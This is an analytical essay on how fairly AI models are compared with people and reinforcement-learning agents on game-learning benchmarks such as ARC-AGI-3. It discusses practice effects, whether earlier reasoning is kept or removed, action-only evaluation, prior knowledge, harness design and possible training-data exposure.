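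If Lampinen is right that people began at chance on the hardest nested sentences, practice may matter a great deal. Their average over the whole experiment would then overstate what an unpractised person can do, and the researchers had tested the model without practice.

ARC-AGI-3 has a similar problem, since people could learn how the games are organised over a session. ARC Prize Foundation says participants attempted about nine games per session, whereas a model in the Standard harness starts each game without its notes from the last one. The foundation has released its human data, so researchers could check whether people needed fewer actions in later games. If they did, part of the human baseline reflects practice that the models didn't get.

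Researchers can make the conditions more equal by giving people as little practice as the model, as Webson and colleagues did when they scored each participant on one item. Or they can give the model as much practice as people by leaving the earlier trials in its context, along with any feedback that people received. The choice depends on whether they want to compare first attempts or learning. If people got no feedback, the model shouldn't get any either, because it would learn more from earlier trials marked right or wrong than participants could have learned without feedback.

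### Whether past actions encourage repetition

Giving a language model more memory by leaving earlier trials in its context could make it less flexible. These models are trained to continue text, and a list of moves that ended in a win is an obvious pattern to continue, so a model might copy its earlier behaviour just because it is in the context.

The best evidence comes from the replayed routes in *Reason to Play*. In one example, a model went to the door, then to the key, then back to the door. It repeated this route on the next attempt, although its reasoning included going straight to the key.

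On levels where creatures move at random, Botos and colleagues found that the smaller models failed to react when creatures were in different places from the first attempt. Copying the earlier route explains this behaviour better than caution does, because the route is no longer safe if an enemy is standing on it. On other levels, repeating a safe route can be sensible caution in a model that has no reason to hurry.

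Seeing past actions doesn't cause the repetition by itself, however. The repetition faded as the Qwen models got larger, and it was almost absent in the DeepSeek models, which had the same kind of history in their context. Repetition also doesn't fully explain the slower wins, since the DeepSeek models still took longer than people to win a level again. EfficientZero had no written list of its earlier moves and needed a median of 40 steps, fewer than any of the language models, but it had also had far more practice.

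These results can't isolate the effect of past actions, because the models could also see their past reasoning. A model might repeat a route because it is copying its earlier moves or because it is following the plan it wrote the first time. Hiding only the list of actions wouldn't distinguish these explanations, since the sequence of positions also reveals the route. A better test would replace the whole first attempt with a short statement of the rules before the second attempt begins. If the model then took shorter routes, the visible record of its first win had probably kept it from taking them.

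## Reasoning access and action-only evaluation

When a harness discards a model's earlier reasoning, the model can still reason before its next move. In an action-only condition, the model has no written reasoning at all, old or new. Action-only scoring, by contrast, counts the moves a player makes and ignores thinking, time and cost. A test can use an action-only condition without action-only scoring, or the reverse. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves but lets models reason as long as they like before each one. Botos and colleagues removed their models' reasoning and counted the levels the models won.

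### Playing without reasoning

All eight language models played the scanner games in both conditions. They solved between 11% and 65% of the levels with their reasoning copied into the context, and between 13% and 31% in the action-only condition. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 65% to 18%, and Qwen3.5-397B dropped from 55% to 19%. Several models won more than 80% of the levels in Bait and Zelda when they could reason, but no model won more than half the levels of any game without reasoning.

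The strongest models' scores fell dramatically without reasoning, but the fall can't have been uniform, although Botos and colleagues call it a "dramatic and uniform collapse". The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 11% of the levels (12 of 108) with reasoning. No model solved less than 13% in the action-only condition, so Qwen3.5-9B must have done slightly better without reasoning. The improvement may be as small as two levels, so it isn't evidence that reasoning harms small models. More likely, reasoning helped this model so little that removing it made little difference.

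The percentages also depend on the choice to count levels a model never reached as unsolved. Each model made twelve runs of nine levels and had to win a level twice in a row to reach the next, so failing a single hard level can leave all the later ones unsolved too. DeepSeek V3.2 solved almost six levels per run with reasoning and between one and two in the action-only condition. Another table in the paper puts V3.2 at 87% and Qwen3.5-9B at 50% with reasoning, apparently because it leaves out the levels they never reached. The paper gives no matching figures for the action-only condition.

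How the models compare with the other players depends largely on the condition. People solved 75% of the levels, and the best model trails them by 10 points with reasoning and by 44 points without it. Both gaps are probably too large, because people moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, and so could try levels that a stuck model never saw. The DDQN, a conventional reinforcement-learning agent, solved 28% after far more practice than the language models had. The main results place the best language model near people, but a reader who saw only the action-only results would place the language models near the DDQN.

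### Two changes in one test

When reasoning is switched off, a model can't work anything out before it acts, and it has no earlier reasoning to reread. Botos and colleagues describe the test as removing reasoning traces from the conversation, which covers only the second effect. They conclude that explicit reasoning is critical for learning these games. That may well be right, but the test can't distinguish between a model's need to think when it acts and its need for a record of its earlier thoughts.

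Separating the two takes four conditions.

| | Earlier reasoning in the context | No earlier reasoning in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasons before acting | *A*: copied-reasoning condition | *B*: not run |
| Model acts at once | *C*: not run | *D*: action-only condition |

If the letters stand for the scores, rereading is worth *A* − *B* to a model that reasons and *C* − *D* to a model that doesn't. The interaction is the difference between these two values:

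(*A* − *B*) − (*C* − *D*).

If the interaction is zero, the two benefits add up to the total drop, *A* − *D*, so each benefit's share is clear. If it's negative, each benefit can partly replace the other, and there is no single correct way to divide the drop.

For DeepSeek V3.2, *A* is 65 and *D* is 18. Suppose the missing scores were 60 for *B* and 55 for *C*. Removing the old reasoning traces first would then lower the score by 5 points, and stopping the model from reasoning would lower it by another 42. In the opposite order, stopping the reasoning would lower the score by 10 points, and removing the old traces would lower it by another 37. The order would therefore determine which change appeared to cause most of the 47-point drop.

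*B* would be easy to run, since the harness only has to delete each reasoning trace after the model moves. *C* is harder because a model that never reasons leaves no reasoning to reread. The experimenter has to take the record of a run in which the model did reason, switch reasoning off, and ask for the next action.

Other tests have the same problem. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that removing a private scratchpad from a puzzle-solving system lowered its score of 57.5% by about 6 points. According to the paper, the drop could come from less thinking, from having no separate place to think, or from both.

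### All four conditions in a file system

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran all four conditions on a small task. A model types commands to move files, and must archive every unlocked log file without ever touching a locked one. The first message lists the locked files. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it was, but not whether the file is now locked. In all conditions, the model's context keeps every event and command, so the model can always work out which files are locked.

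Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, it broke the rule in 1.4% to 2.3% of attempts, and whether the harness kept the earlier reasoning made little difference. Qwen3.5-9B broke the rule in 15.2% of attempts without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

A model that doesn't reason has no reasoning to reread, so Mouseli and Moayedi saved 400 decision points per model from runs with reasoning. They then had the model choose the next command under each condition. The table gives rule violations per 100 decisions, so lower is better.

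| Model | Next command | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | After reasoning | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | At once | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | After reasoning | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | At once | 1.25 | 9.75 |

Access to its old reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's violations by 4 per 100 decisions when it acted immediately, but by only 0.5 when it could reason again. The difference between these reductions is 3.5 for Qwen3-8B and 8.25 for Qwen3.5-9B, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. In this task, then, old and new reasoning largely substitute for each other in preventing violations. They aren't equally good, though. A model can also avoid violations by doing very little, and Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 safe moves when it acted immediately with its old reasoning, compared with 67 when it used new reasoning alone.

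A model's earlier reasoning can go out of date. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but the file was then locked. When the model acted without reasoning again, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if it could see its notes and in 10 if it couldn't. Letting it reason again with the notes visible only reduced the mistakes from 31 to 21.

Mouseli and Moayedi also swapped the reasoning between two histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. With the original reasoning, it never did. A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning didn't reduce violations. These results support Botos and colleagues' view that a reasoning trace does more than describe a move the model would have made anyway.

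The finding that fresh reasoning matters more than old reasoning may not apply to the scanner games. In the file task, the instructions state the rules and the facts keep changing. In Zelda, the player has to discover the rules, and a note that the orange object is a key stays true for the rest of the level, so old reasoning should be more useful there. Old reasoning probably also matters more in longer episodes, and a run of a scanner game can last 1,600 steps. When Mouseli and Moayedi doubled the episodes to sixteen turns, keeping the full traces cut Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model also reasoned on every turn.

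### Removing only the old reasoning

Several other experiments in 2026 let the model reason on every turn and changed only whether it could see its earlier reasoning. In the largest, *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models tasks that involved using software tools over two to eight turns. In one condition, the harness deleted the reasoning from all previous turns but kept the tool calls and their results.

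| Model | Tasks solved, reasoning kept | Tasks solved, old reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Two models became almost useless, and the other six barely changed or improved slightly. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since one of the three models with 32 billion parameters had the largest loss and the other two had some of the smallest changes.

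Baichuan's result looks more like a malfunction than forgetting. The model still had the full record of its actions, yet in the session that Li and colleagues reproduce, it changed directory once and then stopped. They interpret such failures as a loss of continuity. But the model may have been trained on no conversations with the reasoning removed, and the unfamiliar format may have caused the failure. That would matter for a comparison with people, who don't face this extra demand.

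Removing an agent's earlier reasoning can also make it take many more actions without changing its success rate. On one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 tool calls with its earlier reasoning and 410 without it. It finished both times, apparently by working out the same plan again when it lacked that reasoning. A benchmark that counts actions would have scored the two attempts very differently.

The experiments disagree even for a single model. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping old reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 3% to 5% on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark. Li and colleagues found a half-point drop over more than 2,300 sessions per condition. Details of the harness may explain the disagreement, but small samples can also give misleading results in this kind of test. An earlier test of GLM-Z1-32B on 40 tasks showed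 a loss of 10 points, but the loss on the full set was only 1.3 points.

The effect also varies with the task. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by that model's developers, describes consistent gains from keeping earlier reasoning, especially in long web searches and software engineering. They had designed the model to carry its reasoning forward, so removing it also put the model in conditions it wasn't built for. Old reasoning may hurt performance in conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that keeping it lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average results in social role-play, emotional support and appeals for donations, and raised them only in bargaining. Old reasoning seems most useful when later steps build on earlier conclusions, as they do in the scanner games. The missing condition, in which models reason but lose their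 old traces, could therefore matter a great deal there.

### GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning

ARC Prize Foundation ran the closest thing to a four-condition test of a frontier model. It tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies. It ran each setting in both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves hidden reasoning.

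| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

Raising reasoning effort from none to high added 19.6 points in the Standard harness and 3.2 points in the Provider Adapter, an interaction of 3.2 − 19.6 = −16.4 points. At first glance, reasoning helps less when the model has better memory, which matches the result from the file task.

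This number depends on how improvement is measured, however. With no reasoning effort, Astra was already within 3.3 points of a perfect score in the Provider Adapter, so it couldn't have gained 19.6 points there. Reasoning closed 30% of the gap to a perfect score in the Standard harness and 97% in the Provider Adapter, so by this measure it helps *more* when memory is better. A test with harder games, on which no condition comes near 100%, would avoid the problem.

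The interaction also depends on which settings we compare. If we compare no effort with low effort instead of high effort, it becomes +19.0 points, because Astra's score in the Standard harness fell by half. ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy is to use a single run rather than average across runs. From low effort upwards, the Provider Adapter scores move between 98.0% and 99.9% without a trend, so the 99.9% at high effort may be partly luck.

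That drop is strange if effort simply measures how much the model thinks, but Astra's visible notes may explain it. With hidden reasoning switched off, Astra may have done its working in the notes, where it could read it again on the next turn. A little hidden reasoning might have replaced some of those notes and then disappeared after each move. The foundation doesn't offer an explanation, but comparing the length of Astra's notes across settings would be a simple way to check this one. Because Astra could write notes at every setting, none of the settings was an action-only condition.

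If Astra produced no hidden reasoning at the lowest setting, the Provider Adapter had none to preserve, so its 61.5-point gain at that setting must have come from something else, most likely a better record of the game. The scores are therefore good evidence that memory matters, but they provide little evidence about the value of rereading private reasoning.

Astra's results are a reason not to generalise from the open models in the scanner games. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, but it had a memory of the game and was allowed to write notes. We don't know how it would score if it had to reply with only an action each time.

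### Whether silence treats everyone equally

The case for action-only evaluation is that researchers can judge all players on the same kind of record. Recordings of humans and reinforcement-learning agents contain screens and key presses but no thoughts. A language model that copies its reasoning into the context adds thousands of characters of text that the other players don't produce. It can also consult that text word for word, while a person's memory of her own reasoning fades.

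The objection is that the rule restricts what players write down, and only the language model needs to write in order to think at length. A person who may only press keys can still silently form guesses, make plans and remember them. The rule therefore doesn't hinder her, but DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47 points lower under it.

The difference arises because a language model does a limited number of processing steps for each token it produces. When it writes out its reasoning, it can build on each intermediate result, and Mouseli and Moayedi cite theoretical work showing that this lets a model carry out a longer sequence of steps before it answers. A model that must immediately reply "up" has only the steps available for that short reply.

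The action-only rule stops the model from reasoning step by step, while people can still do so silently. The model does some silent thinking too, because it processes the whole history before it answers, and this is presumably how the models won any levels in the action-only condition. Needing to write in order to reason is a real limitation, and anyone who wants to use a model where there is no time for reasoning should know about it. But the low scores don't show that DeepSeek V3.2 can't learn the games, because the same model solved 65% of the levels when it could reason.

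There are better ways than an action-only rule to address the concern that models have an unfair advantage in keeping a word-for-word record of their reasoning. The harness can delete each reasoning trace after the move and let the model reason afresh, or it can keep a short summary, which is closer to what a person remembers. Either would reduce the advantage while still letting the model think. The action-only condition applies the same procedure to humans and models but doesn't give them an equivalent opportunity, in the sense used in the earlier discussion of fairness.

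### What a model represents before it thinks

For some questions, leaving out the reasoning is the right choice. In their brain analysis, Botos and colleagues wanted to know what a model makes of a game position from reading it alone. If the context had also included the model's reasoning, they couldn't have told whether a match with brain activity came from the position or from that reasoning. Reasoning traces also differ in length and content between models, which would have made the models hard to compare.

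In visual areas of the brain, predictions based on the strongest language models correlated with measured activity at about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best reinforcement-learning agent stayed below 0.015. These correlations are small, but in the range of earlier studies of people listening to stories. Trained Qwen models also predicted brain activity more than six times as well as untrained models with the same design. The best predictor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wasn't among the best players, so it makes sense to measure a model's first representation of a position separately from its ability to play.

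Botos and colleagues also support this analysis with the action-only results, which are weak evidence at the lower end of their range. Thirteen percent is 14 levels over twelve runs, or little more than one per run, and the paper mentions elsewhere that people won some trivially easy levels with a single key press. A program that presses keys at random might win a few levels too. The researchers report no score for such a program, though it would be easy to run. The comparison with untrained models is much better evidence that the representations are meaningful.

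A model's first representation can also be a poor guide to what it would conclude after reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi asked their models whether particular files were locked and measured how well the answers separated locked from unlocked files, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last stated value was still correct. When later flips had reversed that value, it scored 0.28, worse than guessing, because it tended to give the outdated answer. After reasoning, it scored 0.77 on the same questions. The model could often work out whether the file was locked, but a researcher who looked only at its first answer would have missed this.

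### Taking thinking time away from people

An experimenter who wants an action-only comparison could try to restrict people's reasoning too, most obviously through time pressure. The scanner games already had a time limit, but sixty seconds per level leaves plenty of time to think between key presses. A limit of half a second per move would leave very little, though people could still carry out a plan they had made earlier, and some would fail because they couldn't press the keys fast enough.

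Psychologists also occupy people's minds with a second task. They may ask someone solving a problem to repeat a word aloud, which interferes with inner speech, or to hold a string of digits in memory. This comes closer to switching off verbal reasoning, but a player can still picture a route through a maze while repeating "the, the, the". Doing two things at once is also tiring in itself, and some of any drop in the player's score would come from divided attention, which doesn't affect a model with its reasoning switched off.

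Neither method makes people forget what they thought earlier. A relay would come closer. Each player would watch a recording of the game so far, make one move and leave without telling the next player anything. The new player could think but would have no access to the earlier thoughts, much like a language model whose harness deletes its reasoning after every move. If each player could leave a written note, the relay would match the condition with retained reasoning. Hurrying the players, with and without notes, would roughly match the other two conditions. People needed a median of 62 steps to win a Zelda level for the first time, so a relay with a new player for every move would need about 62 people per level. Changing players every ten moves would need only about six and would still show whether losing the earlier reasoning hurts performance.

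Asking people to think aloud lets them reason as usual and records some of that reasoning, so researchers can compare it with a model's trace. They could check, for example, how many moves each player needs before naming the object it controls. People say only part of what they think, and talking may change how they play. But for comparing how people and models reason, recording the reasoning of both is more informative than removing it from one.

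### Search as unspoken planning

Reinforcement-learning agents output only actions, but EfficientZero and EMPA plan before they move. An action-only condition therefore puts language models on roughly equal terms with the DDQN, but not with those two.

EfficientZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more computation on sequences of moves that look promising. A rule against writing out reasoning doesn't affect this search or EMPA's simulations, although both let an agent plan ahead at length, which an action-only language model can't do.

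Botos and colleagues even tuned the number of planning simulations EfficientZero ran per move, along with other settings, and chose the configuration that earned the most reward in each game. If a language model isn't allowed to reason, a matched version of EfficientZero shouldn't search. The agent can play without search because it includes a policy network that proposes actions directly. Running it with and without search, alongside language models with and without reasoning, would show how much each type of player depends on planning when choosing an action.

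The match would still be imperfect, because agents of this type train the policy network to imitate the choices that their searches favoured. With search turned off, EfficientZero would still have the results of many earlier searches on the same game in its weights, while an action-only language model has only a list of its past observations and actions.

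## Differences in experience before the test

EfficientZero's weights record its earlier searches, which are experience the agent gained before anyone began counting its moves. Every player brings prior experience to a test, and how quickly a player seems to learn depends on when the count begins.

| Player | What it has before the first counted move |
|---|---|
| Person | A lifetime of seeing and handling objects, and often years of video games |
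| Language model | Training on a vast amount of text, then on problems with checkable answers |
| EMPA | The vocabulary of the games' rules, a simulator, and methods for exploring and planning |
| EfficientZero | Practice on three warm-up levels for each game |
| DDQN | Random weights and no practice |

Botos and colleagues acknowledge that every type of model had some relevant information, counting the training of DDQN and EfficientZero on the levels themselves. The language models' prior knowledge is the hardest to establish, because nobody outside the companies can inspect their training text. The code for the scanner games is in a public repository, so their training text may have included the rules. However, DeepSeek V3.2 doesn't seem to have recognised Zelda, since it wrote thousands of characters about which object it might control.

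### Comparing learning speeds

Botos and colleagues compare how quickly players work out a level by counting the steps each player takes before its first win. They then measure how far an agent's counts are from people's with the earth mover's distance, which is how far, on average, one set of results would have to move to form the other. They use the logarithms of the counts, so going from 20 steps to 40 matters as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000.

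When both players have the same number of results, the calculation is simple. Sort each list from smallest to largest, pair the entries, and average the gaps:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ |ln *x*ᵢ − ln *y*ᵢ|,

where *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the *i*-th smallest counts for the two players. Suppose people win three levels after 20, 50 and 100 steps, and an agent wins them after 40, 100 and 800. The agent took 2, 2 and 8 times as many steps. The logarithms of those ratios are 0.69, 0.69 and 2.08, so the distance is 1.16. That corresponds to a typical factor of e^1.16, or about 3.2.

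The medians in the paper suggest that the researchers also used natural logarithms, which the last column here assumes.

| Player | Distance from people | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (closest language model) | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (furthest language model) | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 22 |
| EfficientZero, warm-up levels counted | 3.22 | 25 |

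The distance measures how closely an agent resembles people, not how skilled it is. An agent that needs half as many steps as people gets the same distance as one that needs twice as many. DeepSeek V4-Pro was faster than people in several games, with a median of 40 steps in Chase compared with 124 for people, so some of its distance of 0.28 comes from winning faster than people did.

The step counts also include only levels that a player won, which makes a player that wins only easy levels look better. Qwen3.5-9B won 12 of 108 levels, but its median step count, averaged across games, was 61, compared with 73 for people.

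### EfficientZero with and without its warm-up

EfficientZero looks like one of the slowest learners by distance and one of the better players in the paper's per-game table, which appears to leave out the warm-up levels. These are the table's averages across games:

| Player | Levels solved | Median steps to first win |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 73 |
| EfficientZero | 80% | 173 |
| DDQN | 47% | 4,657 |

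In this table, EfficientZero appears to solve slightly more levels than people do and to need a little over twice as many steps, but elsewhere in the paper it rarely gets past the first few levels within 1,600 steps. The warm-up may not explain the whole difference, because Botos and colleagues add it only to the steps before the first win on the opening level. The table also seems to leave out levels that a player never reached.

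A comparison of how quickly players learn something new is better if it includes the warm-up in EfficientZero's step count. This may seem unfair, because people's step counts leave out their childhood experience. But each game's warm-up levels kept that game's main interactions, so EfficientZero had practised simplified versions of the games in the test, while the people in the scanner had prepared for games in general.

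### A comparator that was too weak

The DDQN from the original brain study had little practice that did it any good. Besides the clipped rewards, restricted exploration and faulty frame differences, Botos and colleagues found four more errors in its program:

- When the program loaded saved weights, it never put them into the network that picks the moves, so that network went back to random weights.
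- It could overwrite a good saved version of the agent with a worse one.
- It used the wrong counter to time updates to the older copy of the network that supplies target values.
- It never set the random seed, so nobody could repeat a run exactly.

Botos and colleagues also tuned the corrected agent, because a weak comparator makes every other player look better. For each game and each of the two groups of participants, they searched 256 configurations of settings such as the learning rate and how slowly random exploration fades. This came to 12 searches and 3,072 configurations, although they stopped unpromising ones early. They ran a search of the same size for EfficientZero.

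The search for settings is also a kind of experience. The researchers kept the settings that earned the most reward on the same nine levels they used for the comparison, and the step counts don't include play by rejected configurations. This favours the two agents, which makes the DDQN's poor result more convincing.

The DDQN was very unlikely to keep up with people. The shortest schedule in the search reduced random exploration over 100,000 steps, while people needed a median of 62 steps to win a Zelda level. When a person finishes, the DDQN is probably still choosing nearly every move at random. Tsividis and colleagues made the same point about their comparison on 90 games, in which the DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. They wrote that they didn't intend such agents as a serious account of how people learn.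 They took the gap to show how much an agent could gain from human-like knowledge.

The same caution applies to *Reason to Play*. The language models' large lead over the DDQN mostly shows that a player with broad prior knowledge learns a game faster than one without it. It is much weaker evidence about whether language models learn the way people do.

### What people bring to a new game

People's prior knowledge is easy to underestimate because it is so familiar. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured it by removing familiar cues from a platform game they had built. The player collects a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They redrew the game in several ways without changing the shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

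| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as an enemy in place of the door | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Textured background that hides what can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
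| Coloured blocks everywhere, most of them decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

People also explored in a different order. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. With every cue hidden, people's routes looked almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes may therefore understate how hard this version was.

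Dubey and colleagues tested whether the redrawn games were harder to look at, regardless of what a player knew. They ran a reinforcement-learning agent with a built-in reward for exploring on smaller versions of the games. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the walkable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent's performance, which supports the explanation that people slowed down because they could no longer use what they knew. The averages include only successful runs, so they don't show whether the changes made failure more common.

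One change did affect the agent, which needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere on the screen and so treats similar-looking things the same way. The DDQN also has convolutional layers, so its designers gave it some useful knowledge before it took its first step.

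The plain squares in the scanner games hide what the objects are, but a player can still see where they are and infer that two green squares are probably the same kind of thing. Dubey and colleagues found that these two kinds of knowledge were the most valuable to people.

#### Fifteen minutes against 920 hours

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, in *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), recorded people learning four Atari games they had never played. They beat random play within a minute, and in three of the games they reached within 15 minutes the score of a professional game tester who had practised each game for two hours. The researchers also compared them with a DDQN after 46, 115 and 920 hours of play. People passed the DDQN's 115-hour scores within minutes in every game, and beat its 920-hour scores in two. The researchers had chosen those two games because people were known to do better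 than the DDQN at them, and the other two because people were known to do worse.

The comparison with the tester somewhat favors the participants, because their curves show each person's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average over many rounds.

Tsividis and colleagues call the comparisons at 46 and 115 hours unfair, because people arrive with a working visual system and the DDQN has to learn to see. They therefore also compared how fast people and the DDQN were improving when their scores were equal. This helps, but a person with the same score as the DDQN still has better eyesight and a lifetime of knowledge about objects. The DDQN also has far less experience in total, since someone aged 20 has been awake for well over 100,000 hours and the DDQN's 920 hours are less than 1% of that.

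In this study, knowing what the objects were didn't help people play the game Frostbite. First-round scores averaged 356 normally and 417 when the researchers blurred the birds, fish and other creatures into generic shapes, a difference that could easily be chance. Reading the game's manual raised the average to 1,848, and watching someone else play raised it to 1,144.

Differences between the games may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Dubey and colleagues. Players can guess from a picture of a key that they should take it to a door, but they can't guess from a picture of a bird that birds in Frostbite push the player around. The water, ice and igloo also stayed recognisable in the blurred version. Specific knowledge apparently helps when a game follows familiar conventions, while general knowledge about objects helps in almost any game.

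#### When experience gets in the way

Prior knowledge can also mislead. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a visible princess and rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 participants assumed that the princess was the goal, went straight to her and ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Language models make similar mistakes. For example, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 mistook new ARC-AGI-3 games for Tetris or Breakout.

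Even practice on the right task can lower a score. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested a coding agent on mazes, either directly or after seven tutorial mazes with open maps. The tutorials lowered the score from 63.3 to 58.4 with GPT-5.5 and raised it from 60.4 to 62.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol, both at extra-high reasoning effort. Experimenters therefore can't assume that giving every player the same practice helps them all.

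### Knowledge supplied by designers

A system can also benefit from what its designers know, and EMPA is the clearest case. It receives a list of objects instead of a picture and considers 14 types of interaction. It also has built-in assumptions that objects affect each other only by touching, that objects of one type always behave alike, and that games end when no objects of some type remain.

This vocabulary allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different sets of rules for games with ten types of object, so EMPA still has to learn the rules of each game. But the true rules are almost always among those sets, and a person facing a new game has no such assurance. EMPA's performance also depends on how it explores. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its exploration methods with mostly random exploration, it failed about as often as the DDQN. People still have some knowledge that EMPA lacks, such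 as that a game usually has only one way to win. Without it, EMPA sometimes keeps looking for others.

*Building AIs that learn and think like people*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, criticises EMPA because its designers hard-coded so much and tuned it to their own games. The second criticism is slightly overstated, since 17 of the study's 27 basic games came from an existing competition. But the concern about how far the method extends is reasonable, and Tsividis and colleagues share it. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the study's 90 games, including Bait and Zelda. In *Reason to Play*, however, it solved only 6% of the levels in Bait and 13% in Zelda, possibly because the new levels kept adding rules.

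#### The Duke harness

A language model's harness can contain the knowledge of the people who designed it. ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

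The foundation concludes that a harness's success on games its designers know doesn't carry over to other games. BP35 fits this conclusion, but TR87 doesn't. It wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked on, so the high score there looks like a success on an unfamiliar game. Two games can show that the benefit is very uneven, but they are too few to show how often it carries over.

The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, without learning anything. The score alone wouldn't reveal this, so the official leaderboard excludes the public games and harnesses designed for the benchmark.

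Most harnesses are somewhere between these cases. *Tycho* (2026) states that its memory layout, action interface and modelling tools contain assumptions specific to ARC-AGI-3. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games in its harness, 6.4 times the model's score in the official harness. Some of that gain probably comes from better memory, since OpenAI's two general-purpose settings had already almost tripled the official score.

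#### Procedures without new facts

Rodionov's October study tests whether designers can help a model without telling it anything new about the games. It compares four versions of an agent built on OpenAI's Codex. The first, a general agent, uses the same code and instructions for every kind of task. The second changes one instruction, telling the model to stop and report when it is unsure, after which a script tells it to continue. The third also has a script restart the game after a loss. The fourth, a separate agent designed for ARC-AGI-3, sorts observations by level and attempt and requires the model to write an account of how the game works.

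| Model and reasoning effort | General | Stop and report | Scripted restarts | ARC-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The general agent already had the rule about when to restart and the tools to organise its own notes, but it still did worse at every setting. Moving the restart decision into a script closed 34% to 60% of the gap between the stop-and-report version and the ARC-specific agent. In these runs, designers therefore raised scores by supplying good working habits.

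The advantage of the ARC-specific agent over the general one shrank from 26 points with the weakest configuration to 8 with the strongest. Stronger models may need less help, but a model that already scores 89.6 also has little room to improve. The better versions also used more computation. At GPT-5.5's high setting, the ARC-specific agent cost almost seven times as much as the general one, and Rodionov doesn't separate the value of the procedures from that of the extra reasoning.

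Procedures like these complicate comparisons with people. No one told the people who took the ARC-AGI-3 tests how to organise their notes, but many had learned how at school or at work. A model that needs a script to restart a game sensibly lacks something that most people already have before the test.

### Exposure to the benchmark in training

A model may also have seen the test, or something very like it, in training. ARC Prize Foundation found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. The test's coloured grids reach the model as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

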